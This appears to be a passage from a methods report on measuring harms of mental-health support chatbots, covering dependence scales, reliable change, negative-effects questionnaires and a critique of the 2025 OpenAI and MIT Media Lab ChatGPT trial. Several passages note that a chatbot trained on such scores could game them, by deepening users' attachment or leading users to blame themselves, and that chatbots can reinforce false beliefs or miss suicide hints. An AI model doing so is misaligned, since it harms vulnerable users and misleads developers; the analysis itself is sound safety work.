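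The amount of use isn't enough to identify dependence either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. A useful check for each scale item is whether a patient who is doing well in therapy would also agree with it.

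| What the user reports | Would a patient doing well in therapy report it? | Value as a sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to the chatbot when upset | Yes | None by itself |
| Feeling better afterwards | Yes | None by itself |
| Thinking about it between conversations | Often | Weak |
| Distress when it is unavailable | Sometimes, in a mild form | Moderate, and stronger if it grows |
| Failed attempts to cut down | Rarely | Strong |
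| Neglecting sleep, work or friends for it | Rarely | Strong |
| Continuing despite noticing harm | Rarely | Strong |

As the table shows, the PCUS covers mood modification, which is what a support chatbot is for, so a chatbot that works as intended might raise its users' PCUS scores. Developers should report the mood items separately from those on loss of control and impairment. The Negative Effects Questionnaire, a scale for unwanted effects of treatment, also has items on dependency, which were written for therapy.

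Even the strong items can fail to detect dependence. The user whose PHQ-9 score fell from 16 to 8, but would return to 15 without nightly conversations, may never have tried to stop. That user would truthfully answer "very rarely", the lowest option, to the item about failed attempts to cut down. The user who learned a few habits and left would give the same answer. The scale would need another question about whether the person has tried to do without the chatbot, and how it went.

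Reliance that rises in the first weeks and then declines while symptoms stay low looks like a course of therapy, but it is more worrying if reliance keeps climbing after symptoms have levelled off. A single reading can't distinguish these patterns, so developers have to repeat the dependence scale for at least as long as they expect people to use the product.

### Scores close to the minimum

In the ChatGPT trial, problematic use averaged 1.20 (SD 0.35) after the first week, on a scale where 1 is the minimum. That is a total of about 13 on the 11-item PCUS, where the lowest possible total is 11. A typical participant might have given the lowest answer to nine items and the next lowest to two. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 (SD 0.73).

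The problematic use scores show a floor effect. If they followed a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, about 28% of participants would score below 1, which is impossible. Most people must score near the minimum, with a tail of higher scores. This leaves almost no room for a better chatbot to lower the scores. The scale also can't distinguish well among the many people near the bottom, some of whom may rely on the chatbot in ways too mild for its items to detect.

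Scores have plenty of room to rise, but an average is a poor way to detect a rise among only a few users. If 1,000 users start at 1.20 and the mean rises to 1.25, a little over half of them may have moved one of their 11 answers up by a point, which hardly matters. Or 980 may not have changed while 20 went from 1.20 to 3.70. The mean is the same in both cases, but in the second, the share of users scoring 3 or higher, whom a harm scale is meant to find, has risen from zero to 2%.

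The published means and standard deviations don't show how many participants scored high, but Cantelli's inequality gives an upper limit based on them. For problematic use, at most 3.6% of participants, or about 35 of the 981, can have averaged 3 or higher in the first week. For emotional dependence, the limit is about 18%. The true shares could be far smaller, but the full distribution of scores is needed to find them.

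The first-week scores are also an imperfect baseline. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness before the trial but waited a week to give these two scales, because they wanted to capture the effects of some use of the assigned chatbot. That is sensible, since a person can't crave a chatbot they have never used, but the baseline then includes any dependence that developed during that week. Many participants had also used ChatGPT before the trial. Developers who can identify existing users should give them both scales on the first day.

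### The missing cut-off

Counting users with problematic scores requires a cut-off. The PHQ-9's cut-off of 10 has some authority because Kroenke and colleagues compared it with clinical interviews. None of the chatbot scales described here appears to have a cut-off validated this way, and there is no agreed diagnosis of chatbot dependence that interviewers could use.

The closest cutoff comes from research on couples. *Emotional Dependence and Narcissism in Couple Relationships* uses the 24-item affective dependence scale of the IRIDS-100, a longer inventory with which the ADS-9 agreed well, and counts an average above 2.45 as emotional dependence. The reworded Craving items also have five possible answers, but the cutoff applies to different items and to dependence on a person. Nobody has shown that 2.45 marks the same severity of dependence on a chatbot.

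A developer can still choose a provisional threshold, provided they fix it before seeing the data and don't present the results as a rate of addiction. One option is an average score of 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale. Another is to count everyone who reports failed attempts to cut down or neglect of other parts of life, so that each case reflects a concrete problem. The developer should also report results for a slightly lower and a slightly higher threshold. If one chatbot does worse than another at all three, the comparison hardly depends on the exact threshold.

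Counting rare cases requires a larger sample. A comparison of two chatbots needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% of users. The ChatGPT trial had roughly 330 for each of its three versions, text and two kinds of voice. A commercial app can easily reach 2,300 people per group, but most academic trials can't. A small trial that finds no difference in the share of dependent users is poor evidence that the chatbot is safe.

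## Measuring deterioration and unwanted effects

Nobody has validated a cut-off for dependence on a chatbot, but for symptoms, the standard criterion is that a person has deteriorated if their score worsened by more than measurement error can explain. This detects only harm that the symptom scale covers. The PHQ-9, for example, has no item on quarrels with family over the chatbot, shame about using it or delays in seeing a therapist, all of which a user may experience. Researchers use separate questionnaires for such unwanted effects, meaning any negative experience during an intervention, whatever its cause.

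### The reliable change index

Someone who fills in the PHQ-9 twice within a few days will often get two different totals even if their depression hasn't changed. The reliable change index (RCI) divides a person's change in score by the error to expect in such a change. With the formula for that error in Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring (2019), *In the Absence of Effects*, the index is

RCI = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − r))

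SD is the standard deviation of people's scores at the start, and r is the reliability of the scale. SD × √(1 − r) is the typical error in one score, and the √2 accounts for the difference between two scores containing the error of both. If a person's true level has not changed, the index falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. On a scale where higher scores are worse, an index above 1.96 therefore counts as reliable deterioration.

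If PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, the typical error is 5 × √0.16 = 2 points for one score and 2.83 points for the difference between two scores. Multiplying 2.83 by 1.96 gives 5.5. PHQ-9 totals are whole numbers, so a user's score has to rise by at least 6 points to count as reliable deterioration.

In the earlier example, 100 users all started at 14. The ten who rose by 6 points have an index of 2.1, so they reliably deteriorated. The 90 who improved by 5 points have an index of −1.8, which is within the range of error. The mean suggests that the chatbot helped, while a count of reliable changes would show ten people worse and nobody better. Neither is a fair summary, because the mean hides the ten who deteriorated and the count ignores an improvement that 90 people couldn't all have shown through chance errors. The index tests one person at a time, so developers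 still need the average to judge a group.

For the ULS-8, an SD of 0.77 and a reliability of 0.84 give a reliable-change limit of 0.85 on the scale from 1 to 4. A one-point change in one of the eight answers moves the mean by 0.125, so the total has to rise by at least 7 points to exceed the limit. A user who starts at 18 out of 32, close to the average in the ChatGPT trial, would have to reach 25. Few people become that much lonelier in a month, so the ULS-8 will rarely identify an individual who has withdrawn from others.

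These inputs are illustrative, and the two reliabilities of 0.84 are of different kinds. The one for the PHQ-9 is a test-retest correlation, which Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018) used in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* The one for the ULS-8 is an alpha. The choice changes the limit:

| Scale and SD | Reliability | Limit | Smallest rise in total score that counts |
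|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9, SD 5 | 0.84 (test-retest) | 5.5 | 6 points |
| PHQ-9, SD 5 | 0.89 (alpha) | 4.6 | 5 points |
| ULS-8, SD 0.77 | 0.84 (alpha) | 0.85 | 7 points |
| ULS-8, SD 0.77 | 0.73 (test-retest over two months, from the original 20-item scale) | 1.11 | 9 points |

Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it misses day-to-day variation and tends to make the limit too low. A test-retest correlation includes that variation, but over two months it also includes real changes in people's lives, which makes the limit too high. Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring used test-retest figures, while Economides, Bolton and colleagues (2022) used alpha in *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions*, a trial of three short courses on a workplace mental health app. A developer would do best to retest some of their own users after a week or two and set the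 limit before looking at any results.

The index also can't detect deterioration in people who start near the top of a scale. A user who begins at 22 or more on the PHQ-9 has no room to rise by 6 points, and Economides and colleagues left such people out of their count. A support chatbot might have many of these users, and getting worse is most dangerous for them, so developers should at least report how many the count excludes.

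### Why the count is too low

Karyotaki and colleagues call a change beyond the limit "clinically significant". McAleavey (2022) objects to this reading in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*. An index above 1.96 suggests that the true change was not zero, but it might still be tiny. Many people who get substantially worse stay below the limit.

His example comes from Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021), *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, an analysis of 38 studies in which 54% of patients in psychotherapy reliably improved and 6% reliably deteriorated. McAleavey assumes that the changes follow a bell curve and measures them in units of the error in a difference. The only curve with 54% of patients below −1.96 and 6% above 1.96 has a mean of −2.23 and an SD of 2.70. Error contributes a variance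 of 1 in these units. Subtracting it leaves the spread of the true changes:

√(2.70² − 1²) = 2.50

About 19% of a curve with a mean of −2.23 and an SD of 2.50 lies above zero. By this estimate, roughly one patient in five was more depressed after treatment than before, instead of one in 17. For the control groups, the estimated share who became more depressed rises from 13% to 36%.

The estimate depends on the bell curve and on the reliability that Cuijpers and colleagues assumed, and it includes people who got worse by a fraction of a point. McAleavey considers any true worsening during treatment a serious problem. That seems too strict for changes a patient would not notice, but he is right that 6% is a poor estimate of how many people got worse. A developer who reports only reliable deterioration should not describe everyone else as unharmed.

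The limit also produces false alarms. About 2.5% of users whose depression has not changed will cross it upwards by chance. In an app with 10,000 such users, that is 250 people, so the number of users who cross the limit is hard to interpret without a comparison group.

### How often people deteriorate

Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring estimate that roughly 5 to 10% of people deteriorate during treatment for depression and anxiety. The rate is usually higher without treatment. Karyotaki and colleagues pooled the individual records of 3,805 adults from 13 trials of self-guided internet courses in cognitive behavioural therapy, and found less deterioration among those who took the courses than among the controls. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* reports higher rates in both of its groups, but the treated group again did better.

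| Source | Intervention | Deteriorated, treated | Deteriorated, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karyotaki and colleagues | Self-guided internet therapy for depressed adults | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Cuijpers and colleagues | Psychotherapy for depressed children and adolescents | 6% | 13% |
| *Gratitude training program* | Guided online gratitude training (depression scores) | 13% | 22% |
| Economides and colleagues | Three courses on a workplace app (PHQ-8, over two weeks) | 1.1% to 6.7% | 7.5% |

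If 6% of a chatbot's users deteriorate, the chatbot is therefore not necessarily harming anyone, since more of them might have deteriorated without it. A rate below 10% also doesn't show that a chatbot is safe, because people who feel well when they start, or who use it for only two weeks, may have a rate of 3% without it. The rate has to be compared with that of a large group of similar people who don't use the chatbot. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between 5.8% and 9.1% requires about 1,000 people per group, but Economides and colleagues had fewer than 100.

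Comparisons with control groups may also make treatments look somewhat safer than they are. Economides and colleagues avoided a waiting-list control group partly because waiting for treatment may make people feel worse. In Karyotaki and colleagues' data, more people dropped out of the treated groups (28%) than the control groups (22%). If those who left were the ones getting worse, the true gap in deterioration between the groups is smaller.

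These rates come mostly from courses with fixed content or from human therapists. A chatbot that generates its replies could do better or worse than either, so the rates are a rough guide to what counts as unusual.

Measures of deterioration also leave out people who stay ill without getting worse. In Rozental, Andersson and Carlbring's analysis of 29 trials, 567 of the 2,118 patients in internet treatment (27%) had no reliable change in either direction. They cite the argument that an ineffective treatment can do harm by keeping someone from a better one. This could easily happen with a chatbot that is pleasant to talk to and always available. A developer should therefore report the share of users with no reliable improvement after several months and ask those users whether they have sought other help.

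### The Negative Effects Questionnaire

In *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016) developed the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ) to record harms beyond symptom scores. They wrote 60 items, drawing on a consensus statement by researchers, patients' accounts and earlier literature, and gave them to 653 people. Of these, 189 had used a self-help treatment for social anxiety on their phones, and 464 had responded to a newspaper article or radio programme about the negative effects of therapy.

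Each item has three parts. The person first states whether the effect occurred, then rates how badly it affected them from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely), and finally chooses between "the treatment I received" and "other circumstances" as the probable cause. Factor analysis left 32 items in six groups:

- symptoms (10 items), such as more anxiety, worse sleep or the return of unpleasant memories
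- quality (11 items), such as a lack of confidence in the treatment or the therapist
- dependency (2 items), on the treatment and on the therapist
- stigma (2 items), such as fear that others would find out
- hopelessness (4 items), such as no longer believing that help was possible
- failure (3 items), such as feeling less competent

The full scale had an alpha of 0.95. The most common effects were unpleasant memories (38%), stress (38%) and anxiety (37%), and about one in ten participants reported each form of dependency. These are not base rates, because most participants came forward after hearing about negative effects, and people unhappy with their therapy were probably more likely to do so.

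The impact ratings also need care, because a developer who weighted each effect by its rated impact would give suicidal thoughts the least weight of all 32. That item had the lowest average impact, at 1.1, although 97 people reported it. Poor quality of treatment had the highest, at 2.8. Any report of suicidal thoughts calls for a response whatever impact rating the user gives it, as does a positive answer to the PHQ-9 item on self-harm.

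Rozental and colleagues also removed four items on internet treatment, including one about dissatisfaction with the user interface, because they correlated only weakly with the other items. Weak correlation is a sound reason to leave an item out of a scale, but it has little to do with whether the effect matters. Most participants had probably seen a therapist in person, so they could not have had problems with an interface. The researchers note that the items they dropped may still be clinically relevant.

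A shorter version has 20 items and leaves out the failure group. *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression*, the protocol of a trial that uses it, describes it as having good psychometric properties and being suitable for tracking single items. The trial gives the questionnaire at every measurement point to separate lasting effects from passing ones. Repeating the questionnaire in this way is worth copying because some distress is part of effective treatment. Someone who starts facing a feared situation on a chatbot's advice may well be more anxious for a week.

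The same protocol plans to report the mean negative effect at each point. A mean can obscure one severe effect among 19 zeros, just as the PHQ-9 total can obscure a worsening item, so a developer should also count how many users report each effect.

### The INEP and an online version

The Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP) is a German questionnaire with 21 items. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* lists its seven domains: changes within the person, dependence, family, friends, partnership, stigma and money worries, and malpractice. The INEP covers relationships with other people more than the NEQ does, which is an advantage for checking a support chatbot. According to *Few negative effects of psychotherapy in a psychiatric day hospital*, the first six items run from −3 to +3, so patients can also report improvement, while later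 items record only harm.

Several INEP items are poorly suited to a chatbot because they concern misconduct by a therapist, including sexual assault. Rozental and colleagues object to these items, arguing that such misconduct is unethical behaviour rather than an effect of treatment. They also find the INEP's mix of answer formats hard to score.

Researchers have adapted a questionnaire on unwanted effects for online use. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of guided internet-based interventions* describes a 22-item version that covers worries about data protection. The researchers added an open question in which participants describe any negative events and when they began. With that date, a chatbot developer can look up what the user and the chatbot were discussing at the time.

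### Side effects of an internet treatment for depression

*Treatment Without Cost?* (Baumeister, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) shows how common unwanted effects can be in a treatment that works. The researchers randomly assigned 311 people with depression either to Novego, a 12-week online programme without a therapist, or to a waiting list. They excluded eight people whose answers were implausible and analysed the other 303. Both groups could continue their usual care. PHQ-9 scores fell 1.65 points more in the Novego group.

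At the end, people in the Novego group completed the PANEPS-I, a questionnaire on the positive and negative effects of internet treatments. Of 100 people, 22 reported at least one side effect, such as embarrassment or a damaged relationship. Of 97 people, 66 agreed with at least one item in a group labelled "malpractice", and 29 agreed with at least one in a group labelled "unethical procedure".

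The labels make these results sound worse than they are. Most of the "malpractice" consisted of complaints that the programme took too much time or put too much pressure on people to perform (49%), and that it paid too little attention to their personal problems (42%). More worryingly, about 15% feared that they had misunderstood an exercise and become worse as a result, and 8% had learned behaviour they considered very harmful. Only 3 of 93 reported worse relationships with family or friends.

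The PANEPS-I does not rate severity, so these figures count a brief annoyance the same as a lasting injury. The waiting-list group also did not complete it. Baumeister and colleagues had PHQ-9 scores from before and after the programme but did not count how many people deteriorated, so their results can't show whether the people with side effects were the ones whose depression got worse. They found that users who reported more negative effects had not benefited significantly less. This supports measuring negative effects and benefit separately, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

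### What to keep and what to add for a chatbot

Many items work for a chatbot with little or no rewording, but a few would do damage.

| Item | Questionnaire | For a support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| "I experienced more anxiety" | NEQ | Keep |
| "I stopped thinking help was possible" | NEQ | Keep |
| "I think that I have developed a dependency on my therapist" | NEQ | Replace "therapist" with "chatbot" |
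| "I felt that I did not form a closer relationship with my therapist" | NEQ | Leave out |
| Finding it harder to make important decisions alone | INEP | Keep, and refer to the time since starting the chatbot |
| Worse relationships with family or friends | PANEPS-I | Keep |
| Sexual assault by the therapist | INEP | Replace with unwanted sexual or threatening messages |

The item about a closer relationship needs the most care when applied to chatbots. In therapy, a weak bond with the therapist is a problem. But if a chatbot's developer kept the item, a lack of attachment to the chatbot would count as a harm, and the chatbot could improve its harm score by making users more attached to it.

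Other harms are missing from both the NEQ and the PANEPS-I. A chatbot can agree with a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them, or continue a breathing exercise after the user hints at suicide. Both scales were written for treatments with planned content, and neither has an item on false beliefs strengthened by the treatment or calls for help that went unanswered. The NEQ covers suicidal thoughts, but not what happened after the person mentioned them.

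Newer instruments only partly fill this gap. *Help or harm?* (2025) adapts the PANEPS-I to a gambling programme with no therapist, so its items concern the programme's content, tone, structure and delivery. It is a good model for rewording items for chatbots. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* (2025) is specifically about mental health chatbots, but it includes items on their technical advantages, which measure opinions about what the technology can do rather than what happened to a user.

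Until someone validates a better instrument, developers could adapt the 20-item NEQ as in the table and add a few items, such as "The chatbot's replies strengthened a belief that I later found to be wrong", "I told the chatbot I was in danger and did not get the help I needed" and "I put off seeing a doctor or therapist because I had the chatbot". They should test these on users first, as Rozental and colleagues did by having five people think aloud while reading the items.

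Even well-written items will miss some of the worst cases. Someone who still believes that the neighbours are spying on them is unlikely to report that belief as a harm, and may remember the conversation as the first time anyone listened. Someone in a crisis may never open the questionnaire. Rozental and colleagues cite an older model by Strupp and Hadley in which the patient, the therapist and society can each judge the same treatment differently. With no therapist present, a developer needs another observer, such as a clinician who reviews a sample of conversations or a relative whom the user has agreed to involve.

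### Whether users can tell what caused a harm

The NEQ gives patients two options for the cause of an unwanted effect, while the INEP also lets them choose both. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* added "other therapies" to the NEQ's options because its patients were receiving several treatments at once. Chatbot users will often be receiving other treatments too, so they need this option, and probably "I don't know" as well.

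Users can judge some causes quite well. If a message upset them, or a partner complained about the hours they spent chatting, they know how the chatbot was involved. They are much less able to judge what caused a slow change in mood, because they can't observe how they would have felt without the chatbot.

In the workplace app trial, the anxiety scores of 14 people in the three groups that used the app reliably deteriorated over two weeks. But when Economides and colleagues asked users directly about negative effects, only 2 of 233 reported any, and both meant that they were frustrated with the course. That question would therefore have been useless for finding the 14 people whose scores deteriorated. The users may well have been right not to blame the app, though, since about 5% of them deteriorated on the anxiety scale compared with 4% of the control group.

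Patients' feelings about the treatment also influence their answers. Rozental and colleagues suggest that satisfied patients may keep quiet about harms out of gratitude and that dissatisfied ones may exaggerate them. Users fond of a chatbot have a similar reason to protect it, so the most attached could be the least likely to blame it. Asking repeatedly about a list of harms may also make people notice effects they would otherwise have overlooked, or even experience new ones.

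A randomised comparison avoids these problems, but it gives only the net effect. At Karyotaki and colleagues' rates, 91 of 1,000 people would deteriorate without the internet course and 58 with it. Those totals would be the same whether the course protected 33 people and harmed none or protected 53 and harmed 20. Users' own accounts are one of the few ways to look for any people it harmed.

Developers should therefore record every negative event, compare the totals between randomised groups, and use participants' answers about what caused each event to choose which conversations to investigate. The items must make sense to people without the chatbot so that the groups can be compared. A control group can answer "My relationship with my family got worse" but not "The chatbot made my relationship with my family worse".

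*Frequencies and Predictors of Negative Effects in Routine Inpatient and Outpatient Psychotherapy* scores the INEP in the usual way. It counts an event as a side effect only if the patient attributes it to the therapy, and it gives no side-effect score to patients who report any malpractice. This suits studies of the side effects of properly conducted therapy, but in a check on a chatbot it would exclude the users whom the chatbot treated worst, along with every harm that users wrongly attributed to something else. If such a score became part of a reward, the chatbot could also improve it with replies that lead users to blame themselves for the harm.

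## What the 2025 OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies found

Fang and colleagues tracked loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use for four weeks in 981 people who used ChatGPT every day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran the trial with the MIT Media Lab, and four of the eleven authors work at OpenAI. The team registered its research questions before starting, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. A second paper by the same team, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, summarises the trial and adds data on ordinary ChatGPT users.

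### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online service that finds study participants, and offered them $100 for finishing. Participants received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They could use it as much as they liked beyond that.

Each participant was in one of nine groups, because the researchers randomly assigned both a version of the chatbot and a type of conversation. There were three versions:

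- text only
- a neutral voice, with instructions to be "formal, composed, and efficient"
- an engaging voice, with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions

People assigned to personal conversations received a daily prompt, such as a request for help reflecting on their most treasured memory. Those assigned to non-personal conversations received practical prompts, such as ones about saving money, and the open-ended groups received no prompts. On average, 109 people per group finished the trial, and the smallest group had 99.

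Participants filled in the ULS-8 and the LSNS-6 at the start. After the first week they also answered the five reworded Craving items from the ADS-9 and the 11 items of the PCUS. At the end they completed all four scales, which total 30 questions.

For anyone repeating the trial, the appendix to Fang and colleagues' paper is a more exact source for the items than the summary in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The summary names the ADS-9 without mentioning that participants saw only part of it, and it cites an article about a six-item scale for the ULS-8.

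### Average changes and heavier use

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. In the March 2025 version of Fang and colleagues' paper, each fell by about 0.02 points a week, or roughly 0.08 points over the trial. The fall in loneliness is equivalent to two in three participants changing one of their eight answers by one step, and the fall in socialising to half of them lowering one of their six answers by one step.

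Only the first change is an improvement, so the ULS-8 alone would have given too favourable a picture. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. People's answers can change over a month for many reasons, including having answered the same questions before.

Participants who used ChatGPT more had worse final scores on all four scales. Each coefficient in the table is the expected difference in final score between two otherwise similar people when one's daily use is one standard deviation higher. The last column multiplies each coefficient by the number of items in that scale.

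| Outcome | Range of the average score | Difference in average score | Difference in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (ULS-8) | 1 to 4 | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| Socialising (LSNS-6) | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Emotional dependence (five Craving items) | 1 to 5 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Problematic use (PCUS) | 1 to 5 | +0.04 | +0.44 |

These differences are small, each less than one step on one question. They are also hard to compare because scores are much more spread out on some scales than on others. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of participants' first scores gives 0.04 for loneliness, 0.14 for dependence and 0.11 for problematic use. Problematic use looks like a minor result in the table, but it increased with daily use almost as strongly as dependence did, and both increased about three times as strongly as loneliness.

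Part of the link between usage time and problematic use probably comes from the PCUS itself, since someone who uses ChatGPT for five minutes a day has less reason to report preoccupation or loss of control.

Average loneliness fell even though heavier users were lonelier than lighter ones. These findings are compatible because the coefficient compares heavier users with lighter ones at the end, not with themselves at the start. As a rough calculation, adding the two estimates (−0.08 + 0.03) suggests that a person whose daily use was one standard deviation above average would still be expected to become about 0.05 points less lonely. The expected improvement would disappear only at about 2.7 standard deviations above average. The association between heavier use and greater loneliness therefore doesn't mean that a typical heavier user became lonelier.

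### Why heavier use may not be the cause

The researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic, but participants decided how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. The association between heavier use and worse scores therefore doesn't show that use caused them. For example, someone who lost a job in the second week might have had more time to chat and fewer colleagues to talk to. Adjusting for that person's starting score would not account for the job loss, which came later.

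Sociability may also have affected use rather than the reverse. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports three correlations that bear on this:

- People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09).
- People who used it more had a larger fall in socialising (r = −0.217).
- People who socialised less at the start tended to socialise somewhat more by the end (r = −0.069 between starting level and change).

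Initial sociability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in chatbot use, while use accounts for nearly 5% of the variation in how socialising changed. The first correlation is therefore unlikely to explain the second. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that people with few contacts just used the chatbot more, but events during the month could still explain the second correlation.

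The third correlation probably reflects regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A participant whose friends were all away when the trial began would probably score higher a month later whatever the chatbot did. On all four scales, high starting scores tended to fall and low ones to rise. A developer who recruits people when they feel worst will see their scores improve on the PHQ-9 or a loneliness scale even if the chatbot is useless.

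The measure of use also tends to underestimate the time people spent. For every version, the researchers estimated it from the times at which messages were sent. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap as time spent. Otherwise they counted 15 seconds, so a person who spends three minutes typing a message adds only 15 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that the error may be larger for text than for voice.

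### Text, voice and the revised paper

The March version reported that the voice chatbots had some advantages. Among people with the same amount of use, voice users were less lonely, less dependent and had less problematic use than text users. With longer use, though, people with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than text users. A regression represents such a reversal with an interaction term:

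predicted score = a + b × voice + c × use + d × voice × use

Here "voice" is 1 for the neutral voice and 0 for text, and "use" is the number of standard deviations above average use. If b is negative and d is positive, neutral voice users have lower problematic use scores than text users at average use. This advantage shrinks as use increases and becomes a disadvantage when use exceeds −b/d. A developer who tested both versions only on light users would then choose the one that was worse for heavy users.

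The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), no longer supports these conclusions. Its abstract reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions, meaning that any differences between them could plausibly be due to chance. It still reports consistently worse outcomes among people who voluntarily used the chatbot more.

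The March version itself gives good reasons to prefer the revised conclusion. One of its regression tables has 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, a figure slightly below the number of rows of data. That fits 981 people counted five times (4,905 rows) and rules out counting each person once. If the five rows for each person were copies, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would really be about 1.3 from zero, which often happens by chance. The March version's mixed model, which allows for repeated answers from the same person, showed no significant effect of version or topic.

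Comparing people "with the same amount of use" creates another problem, because the version people received may have affected how much they used it. For example, the engaging voice with open-ended conversations was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. If that voice drew in people who would otherwise have chatted little, its heavy users are different kinds of people from heavy text users, and comparing the two groups loses the benefit of random assignment. The undercounting of typing time could also bias the comparison in favour of voice. A text user with the same recorded use as a voice user may have spent longer with the chatbot, and longer use went with worse scores.

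A lack of significant effects doesn't show that the versions were equally safe. With roughly 330 people per version, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of about 0.17 points. If people's first and last scores correlate at 0.85, adjusting for the first score would lower that detectable difference to about 0.09. The differences between text and voice in the March version were 0.03 to 0.04, so the trial was too small to confirm them or rule them out.

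The instructions may also have changed the chatbot more than they changed its users. An automated analysis of the conversations found that the engaging voice used more emotional language than the neutral one, but found no corresponding difference in what people wrote or said. Training a chatbot over many conversations to lower a distress score might change its behavior more than one paragraph of instructions can, so small differences here offer limited reassurance about a symptom reward.

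### Scales that moved in opposite directions

The results for conversation topic show most clearly why harm scores should stay separate. In the March version of Fang and colleagues' paper, people assigned to personal conversations finished 0.03 points lonelier but 0.06 points less dependent than people assigned to open-ended ones. The loneliness difference was no longer statistically significant with longer use.

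Suppose a developer adds the two scores into one harm score. Personal conversations then get 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, which looks like a slight reduction in harm, and the greater loneliness disappears from view. Giving loneliness twice the weight makes the two effects cancel exactly:

2 × 0.03 − 0.06 = 0

At three times the weight, personal conversations appear harmful. The users' answers are the same in all three cases, so the verdict depends entirely on how the developer weighs a point of loneliness against a point of dependence.

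These particular effects may not be real, given the revised paper and the doubts about the March analysis. The arithmetic is still a fair warning because the pattern is plausible. Talking about treasured memories might remind some people of those they miss without making them depend on the chatbot. Support chatbots often discuss such topics, so their developers have more reason than most to look at each scale separately.

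The March version also reported that people with high initial scores for dependence and problematic use improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Regression to the mean alone would not explain this, since it should affect both groups. But the initial scores were measured after people had already used their assigned chatbot for a week. During that week, the engaging voice could have pushed a different set of people into the high-scoring group, and some of them may have lost interest once the novelty wore off. The result therefore doesn't show that a warmer chatbot helps dependent users.

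In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues also found more emotional dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it. Zhu and colleagues reward trust as part of EIBench, so a chatbot trained on such a score might get better at gaining users' trust, an attitude linked to dependence. People could also come to trust a chatbot because they already depend on it.

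### The heaviest users

Most participants stayed close to the required 140 minutes over the four weeks, while a few used ChatGPT far more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* therefore divides participants into tenths by total use, with about 98 people in each. In the highest tenths, socialising fell significantly, and dependence and problematic use rose significantly.

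No significant change in loneliness was reported for these heavy users. If the researchers had used only a loneliness scale, they could have missed the people whose other scores were getting worse. This supports using several harm scales, although a group of 98 is small enough that a modest rise in loneliness could have gone undetected.

A daily-use coefficient of 0.10 per standard deviation describes a straight line, on which every extra minute adds the same amount of dependence. If most of the change happened among the heaviest users, an increase from five minutes a day to eight may have no effect, while an increase among them may have a larger effect than the line predicts.

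A developer should therefore report scores on each harm scale by level of use as well as on average. This requires no additional questions, because the app already records use. The trial must have enough users, though, since the top tenth of a 200-user trial is only 20 people.

Among participants who could choose their own topics, casual conversation and small talk made up a larger share of the chats as use increased. Heavy users were therefore not always looking for support. A chatbot that is just pleasant to talk to could produce this pattern even if none of its replies looked like support, so a developer who examines only conversations about distress might overlook it.

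OpenAI's survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users in November 2024 found only small differences between heavy users of voice mode and randomly selected voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed, though most people in both groups did not consider it a friend. The respondents chose to answer a pop-up with 11 questions written for the survey, so the results don't show how common dependence is.

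### Who dropped out and what the trial missed

Only 39% of those recruited completed the trial, and the main results exclude the other 1,558. To finish, participants had to complete the start, end and all weekly surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row, and have at least ten conversations with their assigned version of the chatbot.

These rules make the data more complete, but they could hide harm. They would exclude someone who felt worse after a week and closed the account, as well as someone who felt better and no longer needed it. If 1% of those who finished became dependent but 5% of those who left did, the true rate would be about 3.5%. These percentages are invented, but the published averages don't rule them out. The rules could also distort the comparison between versions. If people left because the neutral voice bored them, those who stayed would be the ones who liked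 it most.

Participants were paid to use the chatbot daily, so the results could overstate or understate the effects of ordinary use. Some participants would have stopped sooner without the $100. Others had to discuss topics that didn't interest them or listen to a voice they wouldn't have chosen, which the researchers expect reduced emotional use. People who seek out a support chatbot because they are struggling could respond more strongly than people recruited for a study.

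The timing of the surveys also makes the scales hard to compare. Changes in loneliness and socialising were measured over all four weeks, but changes in dependence and problematic use were measured over only the last three. Four weeks is also a short time for someone to lose friends or form a habit that is hard to break.

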